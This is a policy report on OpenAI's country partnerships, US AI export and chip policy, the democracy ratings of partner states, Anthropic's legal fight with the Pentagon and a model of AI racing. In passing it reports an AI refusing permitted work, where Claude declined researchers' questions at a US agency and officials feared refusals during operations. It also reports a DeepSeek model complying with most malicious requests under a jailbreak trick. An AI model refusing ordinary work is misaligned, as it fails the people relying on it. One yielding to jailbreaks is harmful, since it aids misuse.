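OpenAI offered to help build data centres in each partner country, which would keep data there and help local industries grow. It would provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country's language and culture, for uses such as health care, teaching and public services. It would keep improving the security of its models and the buildings that house them. It would also raise a national start-up fund with money from local investors and OpenAI.

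The fifth item on OpenAI's list is really a price. Partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership".

Offering a national ChatGPT may also work against one of OpenAI's own examples. If a government gives one company's product to all its citizens, rivals will find it harder to compete there, however good their products are.

OpenAI aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase. It planned to work closely with the US government, which can use export controls to decide where the technology goes. Lehane wanted much of the world to build on democratic rather than autocratic AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, OpenAI also needed to expand abroad for its enormous investments to pay off.

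Ten days after the launch, OpenAI set out its approach to security. It wanted to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", extend its lead in technology and keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. Partners' data centres are therefore meant to stay behind the best American ones. OpenAI also promised that nobody would get access to its models or internal systems without its direct approval. It would assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, since some models might be too dangerous for certain locations. So even a partner that has paid for a data centre has no guarantee of getting OpenAI's newest model.

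OpenAI added further principles for the programme in September 2025 and localisation rules in February 2026. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows a local version to differ in language and tone, but not in the substance or balance of the facts it presents.

### How many countries have joined?

Eleven countries had signed up by 21 January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*, so OpenAI passed its first goal in under nine months. OpenAI put George Osborne, a former British finance minister, in charge of the programme in December 2025.

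OpenAI also started a branch for schools and universities that January. Digital Watch's *Education for Countries programme signals OpenAI push into public education policy* lists the branch's first eight partners as Estonia, Greece, Italy, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

More deals followed during 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with the Tata Group to develop data centres in India, which has more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* describes Singapore joining the education branch. Armenia also joined that branch, and Chile signed a memorandum in November. If none of these four countries was among the first eleven, the total is now at least fifteen.

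The number of partner countries is a poor measure of what they receive, because the deals differ so much. Chile's covers training for civil servants and help for start-ups. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that it is non-binding and sets no investment. The UAE's deal, by contrast, involves a cluster of data centres costing about $30 billion.

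### A school service and a data centre

Estonia receives ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for education, which secondary schools use across the country. Tens of thousands of students and teachers already have access. OpenAI is also testing a version there that follows the Estonian curriculum and local teaching methods. Neither version requires a new data centre. If Estonia became unhappy with the service, its schools could switch to another chatbot, though teachers would have to rework any lessons built around ChatGPT.

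Norway was supposed to get a data centre with OpenAI as its first customer. In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a project in the northern town of Narvik with Nscale, which builds data centres for AI, and the Norwegian investment company Aker. The three companies planned 230 megawatts of capacity at first and 520 eventually, with 100,000 Nvidia chips in place by the end of 2026, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*.

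OpenAI was to take about half of the initial capacity but could not agree terms with Nscale. Microsoft took over that capacity in April 2026 and will rent more than 30,000 newer Nvidia chips there from 2027. OpenAI said it would still use computing power in Norway, but through Microsoft. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026) explains that this was cheaper under the two companies' existing contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* described the Norwegian site as "dropped entirely". That is an overstatement if OpenAI rents there through Microsoft, though its direct commitment to Narvik has ended.

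Construction has continued. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reported that by September a Norwegian contractor had signed a contract for three buildings at Narvik, with a combined capacity of 100 MW, to be finished in 2027. Norway was fortunate that another large company wanted the space. A week before the Norwegian change, OpenAI had paused its British Stargate project, blaming energy prices and regulation.

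| | Estonia | Norway | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the country gets | ChatGPT Edu in secondary schools | A data centre in Narvik | The first part of a very large AI campus |
| Who controls the site | No new site needed | Nscale | A project led by the Emirati company G42 |
| OpenAI's part | Supplier | Customer, through Microsoft | Partner and first customer |
| Progress by autumn 2026 | In use | Under construction | First 200 MW due by the end of the year |

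### The Emirati deal in numbers

The UAE was OpenAI's first partner country and has the largest of the three deals. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains that people often confuse two projects. The UAE–US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts (5,000 MW) of data centres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is the first phase of that campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI is developing with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

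| | Capacity | State in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | up to 5,000 MW | On paper beyond the first phase |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | Under construction |
| First part of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Expected by the end of the year |

The part of the Abu Dhabi campus closest to operating is 200 MW, or 4 per cent of the planned 5 GW. Khazna, the company building it, said in August that two 100 MW buildings were enclosed and that it would hand over capacity to customers this year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) put the first phase at 500 MW, but OpenAI and Khazna both give 200 MW.

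Running at full load all year, the full five-gigawatt campus would use almost 44 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, about a quarter of the 173 TWh that the whole UAE used in 2025. The country's data centres used about 3 TWh that year. The UAE is building a solar and battery plant and a gas plant, each able to supply about one more gigawatt.

G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. This means a private foreign company is dealing with a firm that is hard to separate from the state.

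Accounts of who will use the data centres vary widely. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the first gigawatt could connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the most advanced models. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said infrastructure in Abu Dhabi could serve "roughly half the world's population". The customers named so far are more local. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to use AI in planning oil production, transport and sales (UA.News, *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję*, 2026).

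The project also needs permission from Washington, because since 2023 companies have had to get a licence from the Commerce Department to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE. In November 2025 the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Al Otaiba said in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) that a first batch had arrived by May 2026. The rest of the campus would need many more chips, so the department will have further chances to change its terms.

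In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the deal as two investments, one in each country. The White House said in 2025 that the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than forty times the cost of Stargate UAE, but that sum covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI.

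Qatar made a similar deal on 23 November 2026. The Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, but only 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company. American companies will use the other 200,000 in data centres they operate in Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) requires controls on physical and remote access and checks on customers' identities, which the department will monitor. It lists the benefits as American exports, manufacturing and technological leadership.

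### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the full American AI "stack", from chips to finished applications. The department invited proposals from 1 April 2026. Companies apply in groups called consortia, and *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes two types. A "pre-set" consortium must be able to supply every layer of the stack and keeps its package permanently on offer. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one deal and supplies only what that deal needs.

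A full package has five layers:

1. chips, servers and related infrastructure;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security;
5. applications for particular uses, such as education or health care.

Consortia applying to the American AI Exports Program should source at least 51 per cent of their hardware, by value, from the United States. Foreign companies can join a consortium unless they are based in China or controlled from there. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, each consortium must name a target market, describe the foreign competition in it and explain how its offer would serve American national interests. Its case is stronger if the buyer might otherwise choose Chinese technology. The commerce secretary selects proposals after consulting the secretaries of state, war and energy and the White House science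 office. The selection criteria cover American policy goals, export controls and cybersecurity, but not how much people in the buying country would gain.

On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia. It had already renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the sellers get faster export reviews and priority for federal finance, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a centre the department is also setting up in Washington as the "primary national gateway" for these exports.

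The package from Salesforce, an American business software company, is an example of what the programmes offer. It combines the company's cloud system and data tools with its own and other firms' models, and uses them to run AI agents. A government that bought it could automate some office work, but would not necessarily get its own data centre.

One early result of the export programme is the memorandum with Chile, signed a day after the department chose the consortia. OpenAI credits the programme with supporting the agreement and calls itself one of its anchor partners.

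In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the government might merely approve deals that companies would pursue anyway, and urged it to use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft. OpenAI's record supports their worry, since the company had signed up eleven countries before the government chose any package. The programme could still make a difference in countries that need American loans, or where a Chinese company offers a lower price.

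The government apparently wants to go further. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the government plans to name more than 25 "AI national champions", possibly including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them win customers abroad.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to cover the supply of minerals, chips, energy and equipment that AI depends on. Its members want to rely less on suppliers that could use that dependence against them, in practice mostly China. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar, the UAE and India followed in early 2026.

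The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. In August 2026 the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Faster trade would help a country like Japan, which makes materials and machinery for chip factories. It is too early to say how much difference the programme has made, and the list of signatories remains the clearest result.

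Membership does not guarantee free trade in chips, though it would in Amodei's proposed coalition. Singapore signed at the start and later joined OpenAI's education programme, but it is one of the five countries singled out in the November 2026 chip rule. The Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning chips might end up in China.

### Who can switch it off?

OpenAI controls access to its own models, so it can withdraw a model or refuse to supply the next one, even if the chips running it are in Abu Dhabi. The American government can't easily take back chips that have already arrived, but it can refuse licences for new ones, which matters more as a data centre's chips age and it falls further behind the frontier. The government can also put pressure on the supplier, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. A foreign ministry that relied on one of the withdrawn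 models would have had no say in the decision.

The host country also has some power, because it controls the land and the electricity and could take over the buildings. It would then have the chips but none of OpenAI's models except the open-weight ones. OpenAI made those part of OpenAI for Countries in August 2025 (*Open weights and AI for all*, 2025). A country that runs them on its own hardware can keep using them whatever OpenAI or the US government later decides, but they are weaker than OpenAI's best models.

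A local data centre can keep medical or tax records inside the country, under the protection of its courts. But the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, allows US authorities to demand data from American companies even if they store it abroad. Records in a data centre run by an American company may therefore be subject to two legal systems.

Partners also lose some freedom to choose their own customers. The November 2026 chip rule targets data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, so operators must find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under the export controls. The same rule formally cancelled Biden's three tiers, but Washington can still downgrade a country.

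The UAE has taken on a physical risk as well. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. Emirati officials are now considering spreading the rest of the campus over several sites, with air defences and some buildings underground. That would cost more and could slow the training of large models, because chips work best together when they are close to each other.

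### Why do countries join?

For most governments, the alternative to buying foreign AI is to build a worse version at great expense. Fortune (2025) reported that most nations still could not afford to build their own competitors, while OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that its programme would help countries determine their own future. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, warned that countries which make little use of AI could fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. Osborne's job is to sell the programme, but the worry is reasonable, because if AI makes workers much more productive, a country that waits ten years for its own model will lose ten years of the resulting growth.

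The same argument can also be used against joining, because the more a partner benefits, the more it would lose if the supplier raised prices, left or received an order from Washington. A service is hardest to give up when hospitals, schools and ministries all depend on it. OpenAI quickly changed its plans for data centres in Norway and Britain, though neither country had yet come to depend on them.

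A government can limit this risk by using several suppliers, keeping an open-weight model in reserve, or making sure it can move its data. The UAE has chosen to accept more of the risk. "We are not hedging," Al Otaiba said in May. "We are not diversifying away." The UAE has cheap energy, a great deal of money to invest and a site that American companies want, so it can still bargain with Washington. Chile has much less to offer, and its memorandum commits it to almost nothing.

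## How democratic is "democratic AI" in practice?

OpenAI's three examples of democratic AI can serve as tests: people are free to direct AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete freely. The UAE, where OpenAI has its largest foreign project, does badly on most of them. In 2026 the American government's treatment of Anthropic also raised doubts about how well the United States meets them.

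### Who are the partners?

Freedom House, an American non-profit, produces one of the two best-known ratings of democracy. It scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions, for a maximum total of 100. Ten of the questions are about political rights, such as whether elections are fair, and fifteen are about civil liberties, such as whether people can safely criticise the government. Analysts propose the scores, and outside experts review them. Freedom House also labels each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

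V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts on each country to answer questions about it, then uses a statistical model to correct for some experts rating more harshly than others. It sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. In a liberal democracy, courts and the legislature also restrain the elected government.

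Both ratings depend on expert judgement, so a difference of a few points means little. The differences among OpenAI's partners are much larger. The table groups fourteen countries where OpenAI has made or planned deals with governments or companies.

| Freedom House's label | Countries |
|---|---|
| Free | Britain, Chile, Estonia, Greece, Italy, Norway, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago |
| Partly Free | Armenia, India, Jordan, Singapore |
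| Not Free | Kazakhstan, UAE |

The UAE scored 18 out of 100 for 2024, the lowest of the fourteen. V-Dem classifies it as a closed autocracy. The hereditary rulers of its seven emirates choose the president, and political parties are illegal. Citizens elect half of an advisory council, but the rulers decide which citizens may vote. In July 2024 a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced 43 people to life in prison after a mass trial. Human rights groups said many of the defendants were peaceful activists.

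The UAE partly meets the standard in OpenAI's first example. People there can use ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. But Emirati law punishes online criticism of the state, so someone who used ChatGPT to write a leaflet against the government could go to prison.

The second example is harder to check from outside. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, and the government has a record of digital surveillance. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed the government was spying on users of ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42. The app's makers denied this. G42's position is also a problem for free competition, since its rivals would be up against a company close to the ruling family.

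OpenAI's main defence is that countries like the UAE will buy AI from somebody, and that American technology is better for the world than Chinese technology. OpenAI acknowledged in its July 2026 principles for national security work that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It said their strategic alignment may count in their favour but "should not decide the question by itself". OpenAI also considers human rights, oversight and the risks of each project, and says it may suspend or end a partnership.

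The principles do not cover ordinary data-centre deals, though they show how OpenAI thinks about such partners. OpenAI's argument about China may be correct. The UAE did agree to cut its AI ties with China, and an American supplier can refuse some requests that a Chinese one might accept. But if the UAE's government watches Emiratis, using an American model instead of a Chinese one would not make them any freer. The argument supports American AI, and it would do so equally well if the United States were not a democracy.

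Anthropic faced a similar choice over investment. In 2024 it reportedly turned down Saudi money on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked message from Amodei telling employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, which Freedom House also rates Not Free. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He believed the region had at least $100 billion to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money.

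Amodei still opposed large data centres in the Gulf. Treating them differently from Gulf investment makes some sense, because a minority shareholder can't seize a model the way a government can seize a data centre. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund chaired by the same national security adviser who controls G42, followed in February 2026. MGX has also invested in OpenAI.

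These investors will share in the companies' profits without meeting any of the conditions that Amodei set for countries in his coalition. A citizen of a neutral democracy might reasonably ask why her country must meet those conditions to get AI's benefits when the rulers of Abu Dhabi can buy them.

### Do political values come with the model?

Calling a model democratic or authoritarian suggests that it reflects its country's politics even when people use it abroad. There is good evidence of this for Chinese models. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and researchers have found clear effects in the models' answers.

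The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 per cent. The differences between Chinese and American models were larger than those between answers in Chinese and in English. This suggests that the developers' choices mattered more than censorship in the Chinese text the models had learned from.

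In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards institute NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, mostly of ability and security. In a test of political content, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. DeepSeek's most secure model also complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The second result shows poor security, which may have nothing to do with politics.

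NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI, so it had an interest in the result. Pan and Xu had no such role, and their results point in the same direction.

Other developers can weaken this kind of censorship if a model's weights are open. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. So people abroad who use a Chinese model may get answers shaped by Chinese political values, but they sometimes have an alternative.

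Pan and Xu's results are weaker evidence that American models reflect democratic values, because American companies have little reason to avoid questions about Chinese politics. A comparable test would involve asking their models about topics that the American government or the companies' owners would prefer people not to discuss.

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did something close to this for party politics. They had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On most questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. The results show how the answers look to Americans and are not evidence of state censorship.

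There have also been direct attempts to influence what American models say. In February 2025 users discovered that xAI had instructed its chatbot Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company withdrew the instruction and blamed an employee. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers, so it is much less demanding than Chinese law, but developers who want government contracts now have to consider which answers officials will see as neutral.

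No independent researcher seems to have published a test of whether the customised versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI offers its partners follow its rule against changing the substance of the facts. A researcher could ask the standard and local versions the same questions about a country's rulers, in the same language, and count the facts each leaves out. This test would reveal more in the UAE than in Estonia.

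A model can also help a government control people without repeating any propaganda. ChatGPT and Claude run on their companies' servers, so a company, or anyone who can compel or hack it, may be able to read what a user typed. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) argues that this makes them unsafe for dissidents, who should run open-weight models on their own computers. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has given AI assistants to activists including Srđa Popović, the Serbian organiser whose skills Amodei wanted AI to make available to everyone. In Gladstein's view, Amodei's own product, Claude, would be the wrong tool for giving dissidents those skills.

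He is right about the risk, though he acknowledges that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak to be the personal agents that activists need. Some of the strongest free models are also Chinese. A dissident in Hong Kong who runs one can keep her questions private, but its answers may be censored. An American model on a company's server would answer more freely, but she would have to send the company her questions, so neither option gives her everything that OpenAI means by freedom to direct AI.

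### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether a democratic government will accept limits on its own use of AI. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which Trump's government calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the department did with Claude.

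That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI could turn these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale", and that the law had not caught up. A promise to use Claude lawfully would therefore not have addressed his concern.

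His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more limited. He thought that they might one day be essential for national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human involvement. He offered to help the department make such systems more reliable, but it did not accept the offer.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude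 as essential to it.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Common Dreams quoted him as saying of its operational decisions, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms." But Anthropic said the department's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two exceptions, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). If Parnell was right about what the department wanted, it could have accepted Anthropic's limits with little practical effect. It seems to have cared more about the principle that a supplier should not set them.

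There is a reasonable argument for that principle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a research institute close to Trump, objected that a critical supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Officers might not know during an operation whether Claude would do what they asked. The department could avoid this by buying from another supplier, and Amodei had promised to help make the change smooth.

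The government went much further on 27 February, when Trump called Anthropic "a radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and issued the formal designation on 3 March. Amodei said no American company had received that label before. Under OpenAI's own standard of free competition, a government shouldn't stop companies from choosing their suppliers, though it may choose its own.

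### Altman's case for trusting the government

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says 'Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.' Which Government?*, Altman told investors in early March that "we have to trust in the democratic process". He thought it would be bad for society if companies stopped working for the government because they disliked whoever was in charge.

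Altman argues that AI companies have no legitimate authority to decide which lawful orders the army may carry out, because this would shift power from elected officials to executives whom voters did not choose and cannot remove. Amodei partly agreed, and Anthropic later repeated that operational decisions belong to the military.

But the democratic process includes laws that let companies refuse a contract and criticise the government in public, as well as the president's orders. Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude on the department's terms did not stop the department from buying another model. On surveillance, Congress had not yet written a law about using AI to analyse Americans' purchased data in bulk, so it had not decided that AI should be used this way.

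Altman did not fully follow his own argument either. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he said OpenAI would refuse to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because such surveillance would violate the Constitution. He also said the treatment of Anthropic set "an extremely scary precedent". So he too thought a company should sometimes refuse an elected government, and the disagreement was largely about how to refuse.

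OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* described the company's deal as safer than one relying mainly on usage policies. Under the deal, OpenAI would run its models in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems, involve its own security-cleared staff and have contractual protections. If this works as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had.

The principles that OpenAI published in July prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". But OpenAI defines the prohibited surveillance as "unauthorized or unconstrained", and a government can authorise a great deal of surveillance. Human judgment also "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", so a weapon could apparently select and attack targets by itself if people had set the target type, area and time limit. Anthropic's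 ban on fully autonomous weapons seems stricter.

Gizmodo raised its objection to Altman as a question in its headline. OpenAI offers its services in all but seven countries, and many of the countries it serves have leaders who never face a fair election. If OpenAI should defer to the US government because it is elected, that reason doesn't extend to the government of the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's principles partly address this problem by applying the same prohibitions to every government partner. But the prohibitions may be difficult to enforce, since OpenAI expects to have limited visibility into some of the most sensitive uses.

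### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

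Her reasons were mostly about the government's behaviour. Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Officials had first warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude through a backdoor, then conceded in court that the company had no such access. They had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a security risk, telling the company "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

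The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges applied a 2018 law on government purchasing. They did not dispute Lin's view that the statute she had applied required a bad motive, but found that the 2018 law did not. The risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

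The appeals judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. They relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had discussed what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The judges also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. That conflicts with what Amodei wrote in February, that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

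Under the appeals ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The rest of the federal government may still use it. In October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to reconsider, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably agree to one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

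### Can democracies correct themselves?

The United States' democracy ratings fell during this dispute. Freedom House gave the country 84 out of 100 for 2024 and a few points less for 2025, but still rated it Free. V-Dem's 2026 report downgraded it from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, largely because restraints on the president had weakened.

Defenders of democratic AI can accept all of this, because they need only claim that courts, elections and a free press can correct democracies when they behave badly. If a democracy and an autocracy both misuse AI, people in the democracy have a better chance of finding out and stopping it. This seems to me the best reason to prefer that democracies lead, and the Anthropic case partly supports it.

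Anthropic publicly refused the government, sued it and won in one court, while journalists reported each step. An Emirati or Chinese company probably could not do the same and stay in business. Lin's ruling forced officials to defend their reasons and abandon some of them. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former security officials, who had served under both parties, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in which they wrote that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext".

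The correction was also slow and incomplete. Nine months after Trump's order, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude was still in force. In the spring the appeals court had declined to suspend it, describing the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. But the former officials warned that other developers would hesitate to add safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to the same treatment.

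Both courts ruled on how the government had treated Anthropic, not on whether it may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans in bulk. A victory for the company would leave surveillance law unchanged. Only Congress can close that gap in the law, and voters can elect a different Congress if it does not.

Courts, voters and journalists also need to know what the government is doing. Anthropic knew it had been punished and could afford lawyers, but a person whose records an agency had searched with AI might never find out. The government's review of new models has a similar problem. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that officials may get access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, under a framework that the White House does not plan to publish.

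OpenAI's August 2026 initiative is meant to help the official bodies that can see secret work. OpenAI promised them $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products over the following year. It will also test tools that let reviewers examine what officials asked an AI system, what the system answered and which other software it used. The reviewers will keep control of the evidence and findings, and the tools should work with other companies' models where feasible.

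This could be useful, because a small team can't read through millions of AI-assisted decisions by hand. The sum is small compared with the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's June 2025 Pentagon contract, and part of it will come back to OpenAI as use of its products. The tools also depend on independent people to use them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. These officials investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies. A federal judge later found that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

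## Does keeping democracies ahead make AI safer?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both argued that a lead for democracies would make AI safer, because developers who are well ahead can afford to slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Aschenbrenner's version. He thought the United States could "cash in" parts of its lead by doing more work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The argument has four premises:

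1. Whoever builds the most advanced AI first gains a lasting advantage.
2. Export controls and better security can preserve a lead.
3. The leaders will spend part of their lead on safety.
4. Rivals would not keep an agreement to slow down.

If democracies don't use their lead to work on safety, being first only determines whose AI goes wrong. If rivals would keep an agreement to slow AI development, everyone could have more time for safety work without racing for a lead.

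### How rivalry affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

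| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| Another team wins and that team's AI is safe | 1 − e |
| The winning AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds another team winning. At e = 0, a team does not care who builds safe AI. At e = 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take the same precautions, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. Neither team has a reason to change its precautions when the gain equals the loss,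 which happens at s = μ/(2e), or at full precautions if μ/(2e) is above 1.

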